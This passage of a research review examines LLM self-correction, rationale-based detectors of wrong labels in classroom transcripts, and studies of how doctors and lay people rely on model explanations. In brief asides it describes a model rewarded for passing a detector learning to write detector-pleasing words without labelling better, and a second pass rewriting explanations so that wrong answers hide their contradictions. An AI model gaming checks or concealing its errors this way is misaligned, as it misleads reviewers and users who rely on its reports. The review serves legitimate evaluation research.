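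Apparently nobody has repeated Zhan and colleagues' experiment on the newest models, but *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested some fairly recent ones on other questions. SAT, in this case, is a logic problem in which a model must find true or false values that satisfy a formula. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE contains expert-level questions from many fields. The published shares of changed answers give these rates:

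| Model | Questions | Before | After | c | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE, multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Only the SAT gain is statistically significant, but the HLE row still illustrates the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro overturned 27% of its right answers and corrected only 16% of its wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose slightly because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% accuracy would fall to about 67%.

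Other recent results are slightly negative. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, GPT-5-mini lost 0.42 points on a second pass and GPT-5.2 lost 1.07.

### The most that repairing contradictions can add

If 3% of a model's outputs contain a contradiction between rationale and label, and a second pass changes only those outputs, it can raise accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. It reaches that limit only if all of those labels were wrong and it corrects every one.

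The real gain would probably be much smaller, because a pass that always changes the label to match the rationale also spoils right labels. Write k for the share of outputs that contain a contradiction and w for the share of those whose label is wrong. With two possible labels,

change in accuracy = k × w − k × (1 − w) = k(2w − 1).

If k is 3% and w is 60%, accuracy rises by only 0.6 points.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that models can often give the right answer after faulty reasoning. The researchers planted errors in models' reasoning on school arithmetic problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, models in the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right answer while the error remained in the text. They corrected the error in writing in fewer than 6% of cases. A second pass that made the answer follow the written reasoning could make many of these right answers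 wrong. These percentages come from planted errors, so they are not an estimate of w in ordinary outputs.

### Why models abandon right answers

Asking a model to check its answer can have much the same effect as telling it the answer is wrong. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested "Are you sure?" on yes/no questions and also measured how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer. The pattern after "Are you sure?" was very similar to the pattern after "You are wrong."

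The researchers then removed parts of the conversation to see which most influenced the final answer. The request to reconsider was most often the most influential part when a model had abandoned a right answer, while the original question mattered more when it kept the right answer. Repeating the question after the request reduced the number of failures, as did extra training on fewer than ten examples.

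Zhan and colleagues' prompt was less one-sided because it included "satisfied" as an explicit alternative to revising. This may be one reason GPT-4o kept most of its answers.

Models can also change their answers without any new reason to. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their request for ten rounds, GPT-3.5-turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions, so whether such a model ends up right depends partly on when the conversation stops.

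Revision can also make answers consistently worse. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, five older models guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review. A second attempt made all five less accurate, raising their squared error by 5% to 29%. The paper suggests that, without new information, a model drifts back towards its default ratings. People who revised their own ratings under the same conditions reduced their squared error by 18% on average, so a second attempt at this task can help.

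A third cause is a mistaken first rationale. The model may accept it and change a correct label to match. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the models they tested often used the review to defend their initial interpretation. This would explain why wrong answers survived the review, but not the changes to correct answers.

### False reasoning from the patient

The misleading rationale can also come from the user. Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee studied this in a preprint summarised in Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026). Their test has 1,430 multiple-choice medical questions and 294 maths problems. The prompts add a user's wrong answer, faulty reasoning, or both, and some also contain an instruction meant to protect the model from these errors.

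One such instruction, to verify the reasoning first, helped some of the ten open models, made no difference to others, and made four worse. According to the summary, the outcome depended on a model's reasoning ability rather than its size. Models adopted the user's wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common mistake and 39% of the time when it was less plausible.

In seven of the ten models, a wrong answer and faulty reasoning together lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. Neutralising one of the two could still leave most of the loss, so Yesil Science's conclusion that a defence needs to neutralise only one doesn't follow. If the wrong answer alone lowered accuracy by 20 points, the faulty reasoning alone by 15, and both together by 25, removing the reasoning would still leave a loss of 20 points.

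Checking whether the model's reasoning fits its answer would not solve the problem either. In *SICD*, Dang, Mazza and Pendgaonkar (2026) wrote ten emergency cases, each with one diagnosis the evidence supports and one it does not. They warn that when a user insists on the unsupported diagnosis, a model's reasoning can follow the false premise and still be fluent and internally consistent.

### Corrected examples in text classification

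*Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tested whether showing a model examples of corrections improves its second pass, using four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters and 17 text classification datasets. Each prompt contained eight texts, each with the model's first label and the correct label, followed by a new text with only the model's first label. The model then had to supply the corrected label.

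The method never did better than an ordinary prompt with eight correctly labelled examples. The two were about equal when the model's first labels for all eight examples were right. As the share of wrong first labels rose, F1 fell, and the ordinary prompt was significantly better once that share reached 25%. Using the same texts in the ordinary prompt made no significant difference, so the drop was not caused by harder examples.

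Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confuse the model about the task. The model could instead be copying a pattern. If the label changes in all eight examples, the model may change the ninth label too, even if that label was right. F1 scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The examples also showed that a label was wrong without saying why.

### Reasoning past a right answer

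Reasoning models often recheck their work before they answer, so something like a second pass can happen inside a single output. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking Past the Answer*, mainly in models that reason about images. They cut off each model's reasoning after every step and made it answer. They counted a case as harmful overthinking if the model gave the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. This happened in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers.

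Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, but a real system couldn't do this without already knowing the right answer. The figure may also include lucky guesses, since a model that answers after every step has many chances to hit the right option. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing should be more common in multiple-choice questions, where they found less harmful overthinking. This makes guessing a less likely explanation for most cases but doesn't rule it out.

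Common early-stopping methods removed up to half of the merely redundant reasoning but did not reduce harmful overthinking. In the 4,842 harmful cases the researchers analysed, the models mostly went wrong through faulty logic or by reinterpreting the image, and seldom through miscalculation.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first complete solution in a model's reasoning with the alternatives it wrote afterwards, using five models on competition maths and graduate-level science. In all ten combinations of model and subject, the later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one more often than the reverse. The two rates were closest for Qwen3-32B on maths, at 13.0% for right to wrong and 7.1% for wrong to right.

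These percentages leave out cases where the first and later solutions were both right, so we can't use them to calculate o. They do give c, which ranges from about 1% to 8%. Jiang and colleagues write that 75.4% to 82.8% of wrong first solutions stayed wrong, but their table implies 92% to 99%, so the later solutions corrected even fewer errors than the text suggests.

Their remedy is to improve the first solution and discard the rest. The software intervenes where the model's predictions in the first solution are especially uncertain, and stops the model from exploring alternatives afterwards. This improved performance by up to 19.0% and shortened the text by 38% to 70%.

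### Outside evidence, training and selective review

A second pass is more likely to help if it can use information the first one lacked. For a medical question, this could be a retrieved guideline or an expert-written rule, and Zhan and colleagues recommend adding such evidence. It could raise c by exposing errors and lower o by confirming right answers. In Jin and Chen's work on code review, for example, the system could change a verdict based on software tests rather than the model's opinion.

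Some tasks let a model check its own answer. In the SAT problems, it can test the answer against every part of the formula. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports that a second pass removed 66% of the SAT errors on average. Among the BBEH tasks, gains also tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). A model can check some medical answers this way, for example by comparing a dose with a published limit, but it usually can't when choosing between two plausible diagnoses.

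A model may fail to correct an answer even when it is reliably told the answer is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* gave models a correct signal that their answers were wrong and compared their revisions with random changes of answer. Some models corrected more errors than random changes would have, and others corrected fewer.

Models can also be trained to check and revise their first answers, as *MedReflect* (2025) describes for a medical model. In the paper's examples, the model corrects its diagnosis while DeepSeek-R1 keeps a wrong one. Selected examples can't show how often the trained model would change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, so they don't establish that it corrects more errors than it adds.

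A system can also choose which answers to revise. In a 2026 study of 29 open models, Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. They used signals such as the model's confidence and the answer's format. On yes/no reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%.

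The selection did not always work. On a causal reasoning task, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but when the classifier determined which answers to change, accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not confirm that every classifier was tuned without the test data.

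## Classroom transcripts: using the rationale to predict a wrong label

Zhang's classifiers predicted from a model's first answer whether that answer was worth revising. A similar classifier can pick out labels for people to check, and it may need only the rationale. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of school maths lessons. Its error detector used a model's rationale for a label, but not the lesson transcript, and correctly predicted whether the label was right 81% of the time.

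### The lessons and the labels

Experts in maths teaching had already labelled what the teachers were doing each time they spoke in 63 lessons. The labels cover six "talk moves": restating a student's words exactly, revoicing them in different words, pressing for accuracy, pressing for reasoning, getting students to relate to one another's ideas, and keeping everyone together by making sure the class is following. The experts agreed very closely (Cohen's kappa above 0.90), and their labels served as the correct answers.

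GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now superseded, labelled the same transcripts. The prompt defined the moves but gave no worked examples. It told the models to write a short reason only when they found a move, which produced 30,300 pairs of label and reason. Ahtisham and colleagues call these 30,300 teacher utterances, but they cover only about 10,500 different utterances, each labelled by up to four models.

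The detector had no rationale to analyze when a model found no move. It could therefore detect only false positives, as was the case with the second call in the email study.

### How the detector works

The researchers turned each reason into a list of numbers, one for each of up to 3,227 words. They used a standard weighting called TF-IDF, which in its usual form is

weight of a word = times it appears in the reason × log(number of reasons / number of reasons containing it).

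A word found in almost every reason, such as "teacher", gets a weight near zero, and a rarer one, such as "verbatim", gets a high weight. The method ignores word order.

The best of five detectors was a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on whether the label is right. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the word weights, so it can use combinations such as "not" with "verbatim". The researchers trained the detectors on 24,190 reasons and tested them on the other 6,110. They kept all the reasons from a lesson in the same set so that a detector trained on GPT-5's reason for an utterance would not be tested on o3's reason for the same utterance.

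Of the labels the random forest accepted, 80.7% were right, and it accepted 85.4% of all the right labels, for an F1 of 0.83. These figures imply that 54% of all the labels were right and that the random forest rejected about 76% of the wrong ones. The reported margin of error, ±0.009, is about what one would get by treating all 6,110 reasons as independent. But the reasons come from only about a dozen lessons, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

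The study's baseline, a simpler classifier called logistic regression, scored 0.80. It used the same word weights, so the comparison shows only that the random forest used them slightly better. Accepting every label without reading the reasons would give an F1 of about 0.70, so the reasons contain useful information.

### Results for each talk move

Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, ran six models, including these four, on the same transcripts. Their results show how often the labels for each move were right, which makes the detector's scores easier to interpret. Ahtisham and colleagues trained each detector in the last column on the reasons for one move only. The ranges cover the four models.

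| Move | Labels that were right | F1 from accepting every label | F1 of specialist detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing for accuracy | 58–65% | 0.73–0.79 | 0.86 |
| Restating | 42–63% | 0.59–0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pressing for reasoning | 15–17% | 0.26–0.29 | 0.48 |
| Relating to others' ideas | 49–58% | 0.66–0.73 | 0.46 |

For pressing for reasoning, the detector scored 0.48, much better than accepting every label would have, because only about one label in six was right. For relating to others' ideas, the specialist detector tripled the general detector's score of 0.15 but still did worse than accepting every label.

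The specialists are also a stricter test of whether a reason helps to judge an individual label. A reason usually describes the move the model chose, so the general detector could learn to reject most reasons that describe pressing for reasoning simply because most of those labels were wrong. This shortcut would not help a specialist, because all its reasons concern the same move.

The general detector worked best on o3 and GPT-5, with F1 scores above 0.85, and worst on Claude, at 0.75. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's rationales for wrong labels read more like its rationales for right ones. But Claude's labels were also less accurate in Vanacore and Kizilcec's tests, which alone would lower this kind of F1 score.

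### The wording of wrong reasons

Ahtisham and colleagues also found that reasons for wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". Causal words such as "because" were more common in reasons for right labels (0.18 per 100 words, compared with 0.12 for wrong labels). Even at the higher rate, only about one in 28 reasons of 20 words would contain a causal word, so this difference helps little in judging a single label.

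For most moves, the reasons for wrong labels were also longer. The exception was relating to others' ideas, where a good reason has to describe the teacher and at least two students. *U-Space* (2026) also found longer reasoning for wrong answers on four sets of questions, with median lengths 1.33 to 4.79 times those for right answers, but the lengths overlapped too much to judge a single answer reliably by length.

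Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the hedges as signs of the model's uncertainty, but their examples don't clearly support this. In one reason given for a wrong label, the teacher is clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. In another, the teacher suggests that "dis" might mean "wrong". In both, "might" seems to qualify an idea from the lesson rather than express doubt about the label.

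The detector may not have used these hedges much anyway. The researchers removed very common words before training it, and some standard lists of such words include "might" and "could".

Other words are more closely tied to the definitions. For restating, "verbatim" and "exactly" predicted a correct label, while "clarify" and "rephrase" predicted a wrong one. In one rationale for a wrong restating label, the teacher repeated part of what a student had said, "changing the words". This contradicts the label, because restating means repeating the exact words. Other rationales for wrong labels contain no obvious contradiction. In one for pressing for reasoning, the teacher elicits an explanation of the students' "thinking", which sounds like a good fit.

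### Why an unfaithful rationale can still help

In this invented example, a model labels an utterance as pressing for reasoning whenever it contains the word "why". Its reasons never mention this rule, so they are unfaithful. When one teacher asks, "Why is it a half?", the model writes that the teacher asks the student to justify the answer. When another teacher says, "That's why we line up the decimal points," the model has no question to cite, so it writes that the teacher encourages students to reflect on their thinking.

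The same rule produced both labels, but the second utterance fits the category badly and the reason for it is vaguer. After enough examples like these, a detector could learn that "encourages" and "reflect" often accompany wrong labels. It needs only a statistical link between the wording and the errors:

p(wrong label | wording) ≠ p(wrong label).

The wording doesn't have to describe what produced the label, or even be true.

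Difficult items may produce both more errors and vaguer reasons, but there is some evidence that difficulty does not fully explain the link between the two. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts while controlling for the item, the model and the length of the reasoning. In one of two tasks, the reasoning contained more hedges when the answer was wrong, while the other task showed no significant difference.

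The detector rejects a label when its rationale contains wording that often accompanied errors in the past. It doesn't check whether the rationale is true or identify the correct label. An accepted label can still have an unfaithful rationale, so a lender couldn't use such a detector to justify the reasons in a refusal letter.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

Suppose a research team has 1,000 labels and asks people to check only those the detector rejects. The table applies the rates from the classroom study to two invented batches, one with as many errors as in that study and one from a more accurate model.

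| | 460 wrong labels | 100 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reviewed | 429 | 207 |
| Errors caught | 350 | 76 |
| Errors missed | 110 | 24 |
| Right labels reviewed | 79 | 131 |
| Errors caught by reviewing as many labels at random | 197 | 21 |

If the reviewers correct every error they see, accuracy rises from 54% to 89% in the first batch and from 90% to 97.6% in the second, though in practice they may miss some. Most of the labels they review in the second batch are already correct, because that batch has many more correct labels for the detector to reject by mistake. A second pass that automatically changed every rejected label would make all 131 of these correct labels wrong.

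The team can also rank the labels from most to least suspicious and review them in that order until time runs out.

### Asking a model how likely an error is

The classroom detector learned from 24,190 labels that the researchers could compare with the experts' answers, but many projects lack such data. ACT (Annotation with Critical Thinking), the method in *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), doesn't need this training. One model labels each item, a second model call estimates the probability that the label is wrong, and people review the labels with the highest estimates.

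Lin and colleagues tested ACT on six sets of images, tweets and medical questions, using models that are now old. They used the datasets' own labels in place of human reviewers, so the simulated reviewers never made mistakes.

One set contained 940 yes/no questions about medical scans, of which GPT-4o answered about 283 wrongly. The researchers allowed the same number of reviews. When GPT-4o's estimates of its own errors guided the reviews, they caught 160 errors and raised accuracy from 69.9% to 86.9%. Random review caught 85. Five other models estimated GPT-4o's errors about as well, with reviews catching between 149 and 170.

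ACT was less useful for tweets that GPT-4o had labelled as ironic or not. The published figures imply that GPT-4o's own estimates caught about 376 of its 967 errors, only slightly more than the 327 caught by random review. The best of the other models caught about 512.

The second model could find suspicious labels without seeing the first model's rationale. Lin and colleagues tried four prompts, one of which included that rationale. The prompt that worked best on four of the six datasets gave the second model only the item and its label and had it write its own reasoning.

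They recommend estimating the error rate from a small human-labelled sample, then allowing extra reviews equal to about 10% of the dataset. On most datasets, some errors remained until people had reviewed almost everything. Even so, on five of the six datasets, models trained on ACT's labels with an adjusted training method came within 2 percentage points of the accuracy of models trained entirely on human labels.

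### New subjects, new models and confident wording

Ahtisham and colleagues tested their detector only on maths lessons. Words such as "numerator" would help little in a history lesson, and the researchers did not test whether the detector's other signals would work in other subjects. Changing the prompt could also be a problem. Vanacore and Kizilcec found that adding every example from the experts' coding manual raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa from 0.38 to 0.57. A better prompt could also change the wording of the model's reasons, and a detector trained on the old reasons might not work as well on the new ones.

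*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) shows how unstable such signals can be, though its evidence comes from long reasoning about maths and science rather than short rationales. On one set of maths problems, the number of hedges in Qwen3-8B's reasoning predicted errors with an AUC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the effect of length, the AUC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. For all eight models tested, length itself predicted errors less well on other sets of questions. Length is less likely to distort the classroom figures for hedging because they are rates per 100 words.

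Althoubi also fitted an error predictor to one family of models and applied it to another. The predictor usually still ranked answers fairly well, but its probabilities could be far off. A team that changes models should therefore check a new sample of labels before deciding which scores need review.

Many wrong answers contain no hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version with key information missing. The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers, and hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes models that insert a marker in their reasoning to signal uncertainty, but they sometimes mark right answers and leave wrong ones unmarked.

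Apparently nobody has tested a rationale-based detector on a model before and after training the model to sound certain. If that training removed hedges from the rationales for correct and incorrect labels alike, hedging would no longer help predict a wrong label. Words tied to the definitions, such as "rephrase", might still help. But if developers rewarded a model for passing the detector, it could learn to write "verbatim" more often without labelling more accurately.

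## Doctors and lay users who read a model's explanation

Many systems rely on a person reading a single rationale to notice a wrong label. That person doesn't have the thousands of past rationales from which a detector can learn which wording tends to accompany errors.

Experiments on how people use a model's explanations usually measure how often they follow the model when it is right and how often they correct it when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes people more trusting would raise the first figure and lower the second. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who see only the label. Some well-known experiments don't make this comparison, because they test the effect of wrong advice.

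### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 100 university students to choose the missing panel in each of ten visual patterns. Some students worked alone. The others saw a model's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the image or the model's probability for every option. The researchers chose the patterns so that the model was right on six and wrong on four.

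The 20 students who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers (13 of 80), and the 20 who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% (30 of 80). The August 2026 revision of the paper reports no significant difference in error correction between the kinds of support (p = .055). It concludes, more cautiously than the first version, that the best kind of support depends on the task.

The two groups also saw answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, wrote the explanations, and DCNet, a neural network trained on this type of puzzle, produced the probabilities. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's. The probabilities could also have helped by showing the model's second choice. Students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many who doubted the model's answer would not have known what to choose instead.

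In another experiment, 80 students answered ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and again six were right and four were wrong.

| Task | Shown with the model's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
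| Logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic | Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, the model's explanations helped students follow its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Students' overall accuracy was 72.5% with the explanations and 48.5% with the answer alone. The paper prints identical test statistics for corrections and for overall accuracy, and one set may be a copying error, so it is less certain that the difference in corrections is significant. Even with the explanations, students corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

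Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments better than visual patterns. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also proposes that explanations help people catch errors when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. A student can compare an explanation of a logic question with the text line by line, but checking a description of the pattern in a visual puzzle may take nearly as much work as solving the puzzle.

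Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer puzzles first alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and finally after seeing a written explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on a model's predictions but not their average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the model when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or none.

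### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image classifier labelled ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. One group saw the classifier's label and confidence, and another also saw an explanation by GPT-4V, an old language model that accepts images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

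GPT-4V generated an argument for a label that another model had chosen, so its explanation could not be a report of its own decision. The label alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With the explanation added, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1 points.

The explanation was useful overall because the classifier was usually right. It added 4.8 points when the label was right and cost a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If p is the classifier's accuracy, the two effects cancel out when

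4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), so p = 0.58.

If these effects held for other classifiers, people would be less accurate with explanations than with the label alone whenever the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time. Even above that level, explanations could do more harm than good if the errors they added were missed melanomas.

In one case, the classifier mislabelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation supported the label rather than contradicting it. A reader without medical training had little reason to doubt the explanation.

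Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease shown in a photograph. Wrong suggestions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. This is weaker evidence that physicians resist wrong suggestions than it seems, because they were right in only 11.5% of cases before they saw any suggestion, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, since the students relied on the model more than the physicians did.

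When physicians saw the model's suggestion also seemed to matter. Xu and colleagues measured the share of people who were right only when the model was right. Among physicians who saw written explanations, this share was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the model's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. But the researchers divided the 153 physicians among eight conditions, so the difference amounts to only about four people.

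### Radiologists reading step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a clearer benefit for specialists. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. GPT-4, also an old model, gave some of them a short answer, some a list of five possible diagnoses and some a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those who had no help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief justification, so the second comparison does not cleanly test a label with a rationale against a label without one.

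Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors, but the comparison with the short answer doesn't clearly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, while the published figures imply about 28% with the short answer. When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists adopted that first choice at least 63% of the time. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned and 75% when it gave a short answer. However, the benefit remained significant in an analysis that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

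The study also includes a few wrong diagnoses with correct explanations, the closest any of these medical experiments comes to a visible contradiction. In the short-answer group, radiologists adopted 25.0% of these diagnoses, compared with 30.6% when the explanation was also wrong. The percentages imply that only two cases had a correct explanation and a wrong diagnosis, so the difference is weak evidence. The step-by-step group saw no such cases. A correct explanation also may not contradict the wrong diagnosis if, for instance, it describes the scan accurately but leaves out the decisive finding.

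### Experiments on wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

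Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% for the physicians with accurate advice and 73.3% for those with some flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected scores only on those three, the group with flawed advice scored about 23 points lower on them. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice could be larger. Both groups had access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice, not the effect of adding a written explanation.

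Physicians may also follow a wrong label that comes with no explanation. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

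The labels were false. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the correct answer was 50.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

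In the first experiment, the physicians treated an average of about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they had only about three untreated patients for comparison. They also had no other information about the patients, and Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI system. In a real clinic, a medical history or a second test might give a physician more reason to question the label.

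An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, also tested suggested labels. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms, each shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

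In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the label alone accounted for 14.6 of the 21.1 points that lay people lost, so removing the rationale would not stop people from following wrong labels.

### Explanations with a visible contradiction

Most of the explanations in these experiments supported the model's answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also looked at explanations that did not. In a preliminary study, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked several more questions, and reached the right answer.

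In the main experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult yes/no or either/or questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. ChatGPT-4o had written Theta's explanations in advance. To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers asked it why those answers were correct, much as Nghiem and colleagues had asked their models to defend wrong labels. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

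| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

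Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent, a significant difference. Without an explanation, they agreed with about 73%. The inconsistencies removed roughly all of the extra trust that explanations produced, but participants still agreed with most of the wrong answers.

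Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, and Kim and colleagues did not create the inconsistencies or assign them at random, so participants may have doubted those three answers for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers was inconsistent, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people abandon a right answer.

Readers also have to notice the contradiction. Kim and colleagues expected most people to spot those in their study, because the explanations were under 180 words and required no specialist knowledge. But to notice one in ChatGPT Health's advice about diabetic ketoacidosis, a patient would need to know that the condition is always an emergency.

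### What a second pass might hide

In all three of Kim and colleagues' inconsistent explanations, the facts supported the right answer. A second pass that changed the answer to match those facts would have corrected all three. But a model told to make its explanation and answer agree can also keep the answer and rewrite the explanation. In the example about water, it could delete the two percentages, which would leave the answer wrong and remove the reader's easiest way to notice the error.

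If this experiment's figures applied, the share of readers who accepted such an answer could rise from about 70% to 83%. This is an inference, because Kim and colleagues did not test rewritten explanations, which might be more or less convincing than the consistent ones they used.

The harm from rewriting explanations without correcting labels depends on how many contradictory outputs have wrong labels. Suppose a model with two possible labels produces 1,000 outputs, 30 of them contradictory, and 18 of those have the wrong label. Readers who see the contradictions accept about 12.5 of the wrong labels (69.7% of 18). If a second pass rewrites the explanations but leaves the labels unchanged, readers accept about 15, which is two or three more.

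Leaving the contradictions visible could also make readers doubt right labels. If readers became as suspicious of right labels as of wrong ones, they would reject one or two more of the 12 right labels. Leaving the contradictions visible would then help on balance only if more than half of the contradictory outputs had wrong labels.

A system could make better use of the contradictions by sending all 30 outputs to a qualified reviewer, who might find up to 18 errors. It would have to record each contradiction before a second pass rewrites anything. Kim and colleagues also suggest highlighting inconsistencies for users, but recommend testing any such feature with them before releasing it.
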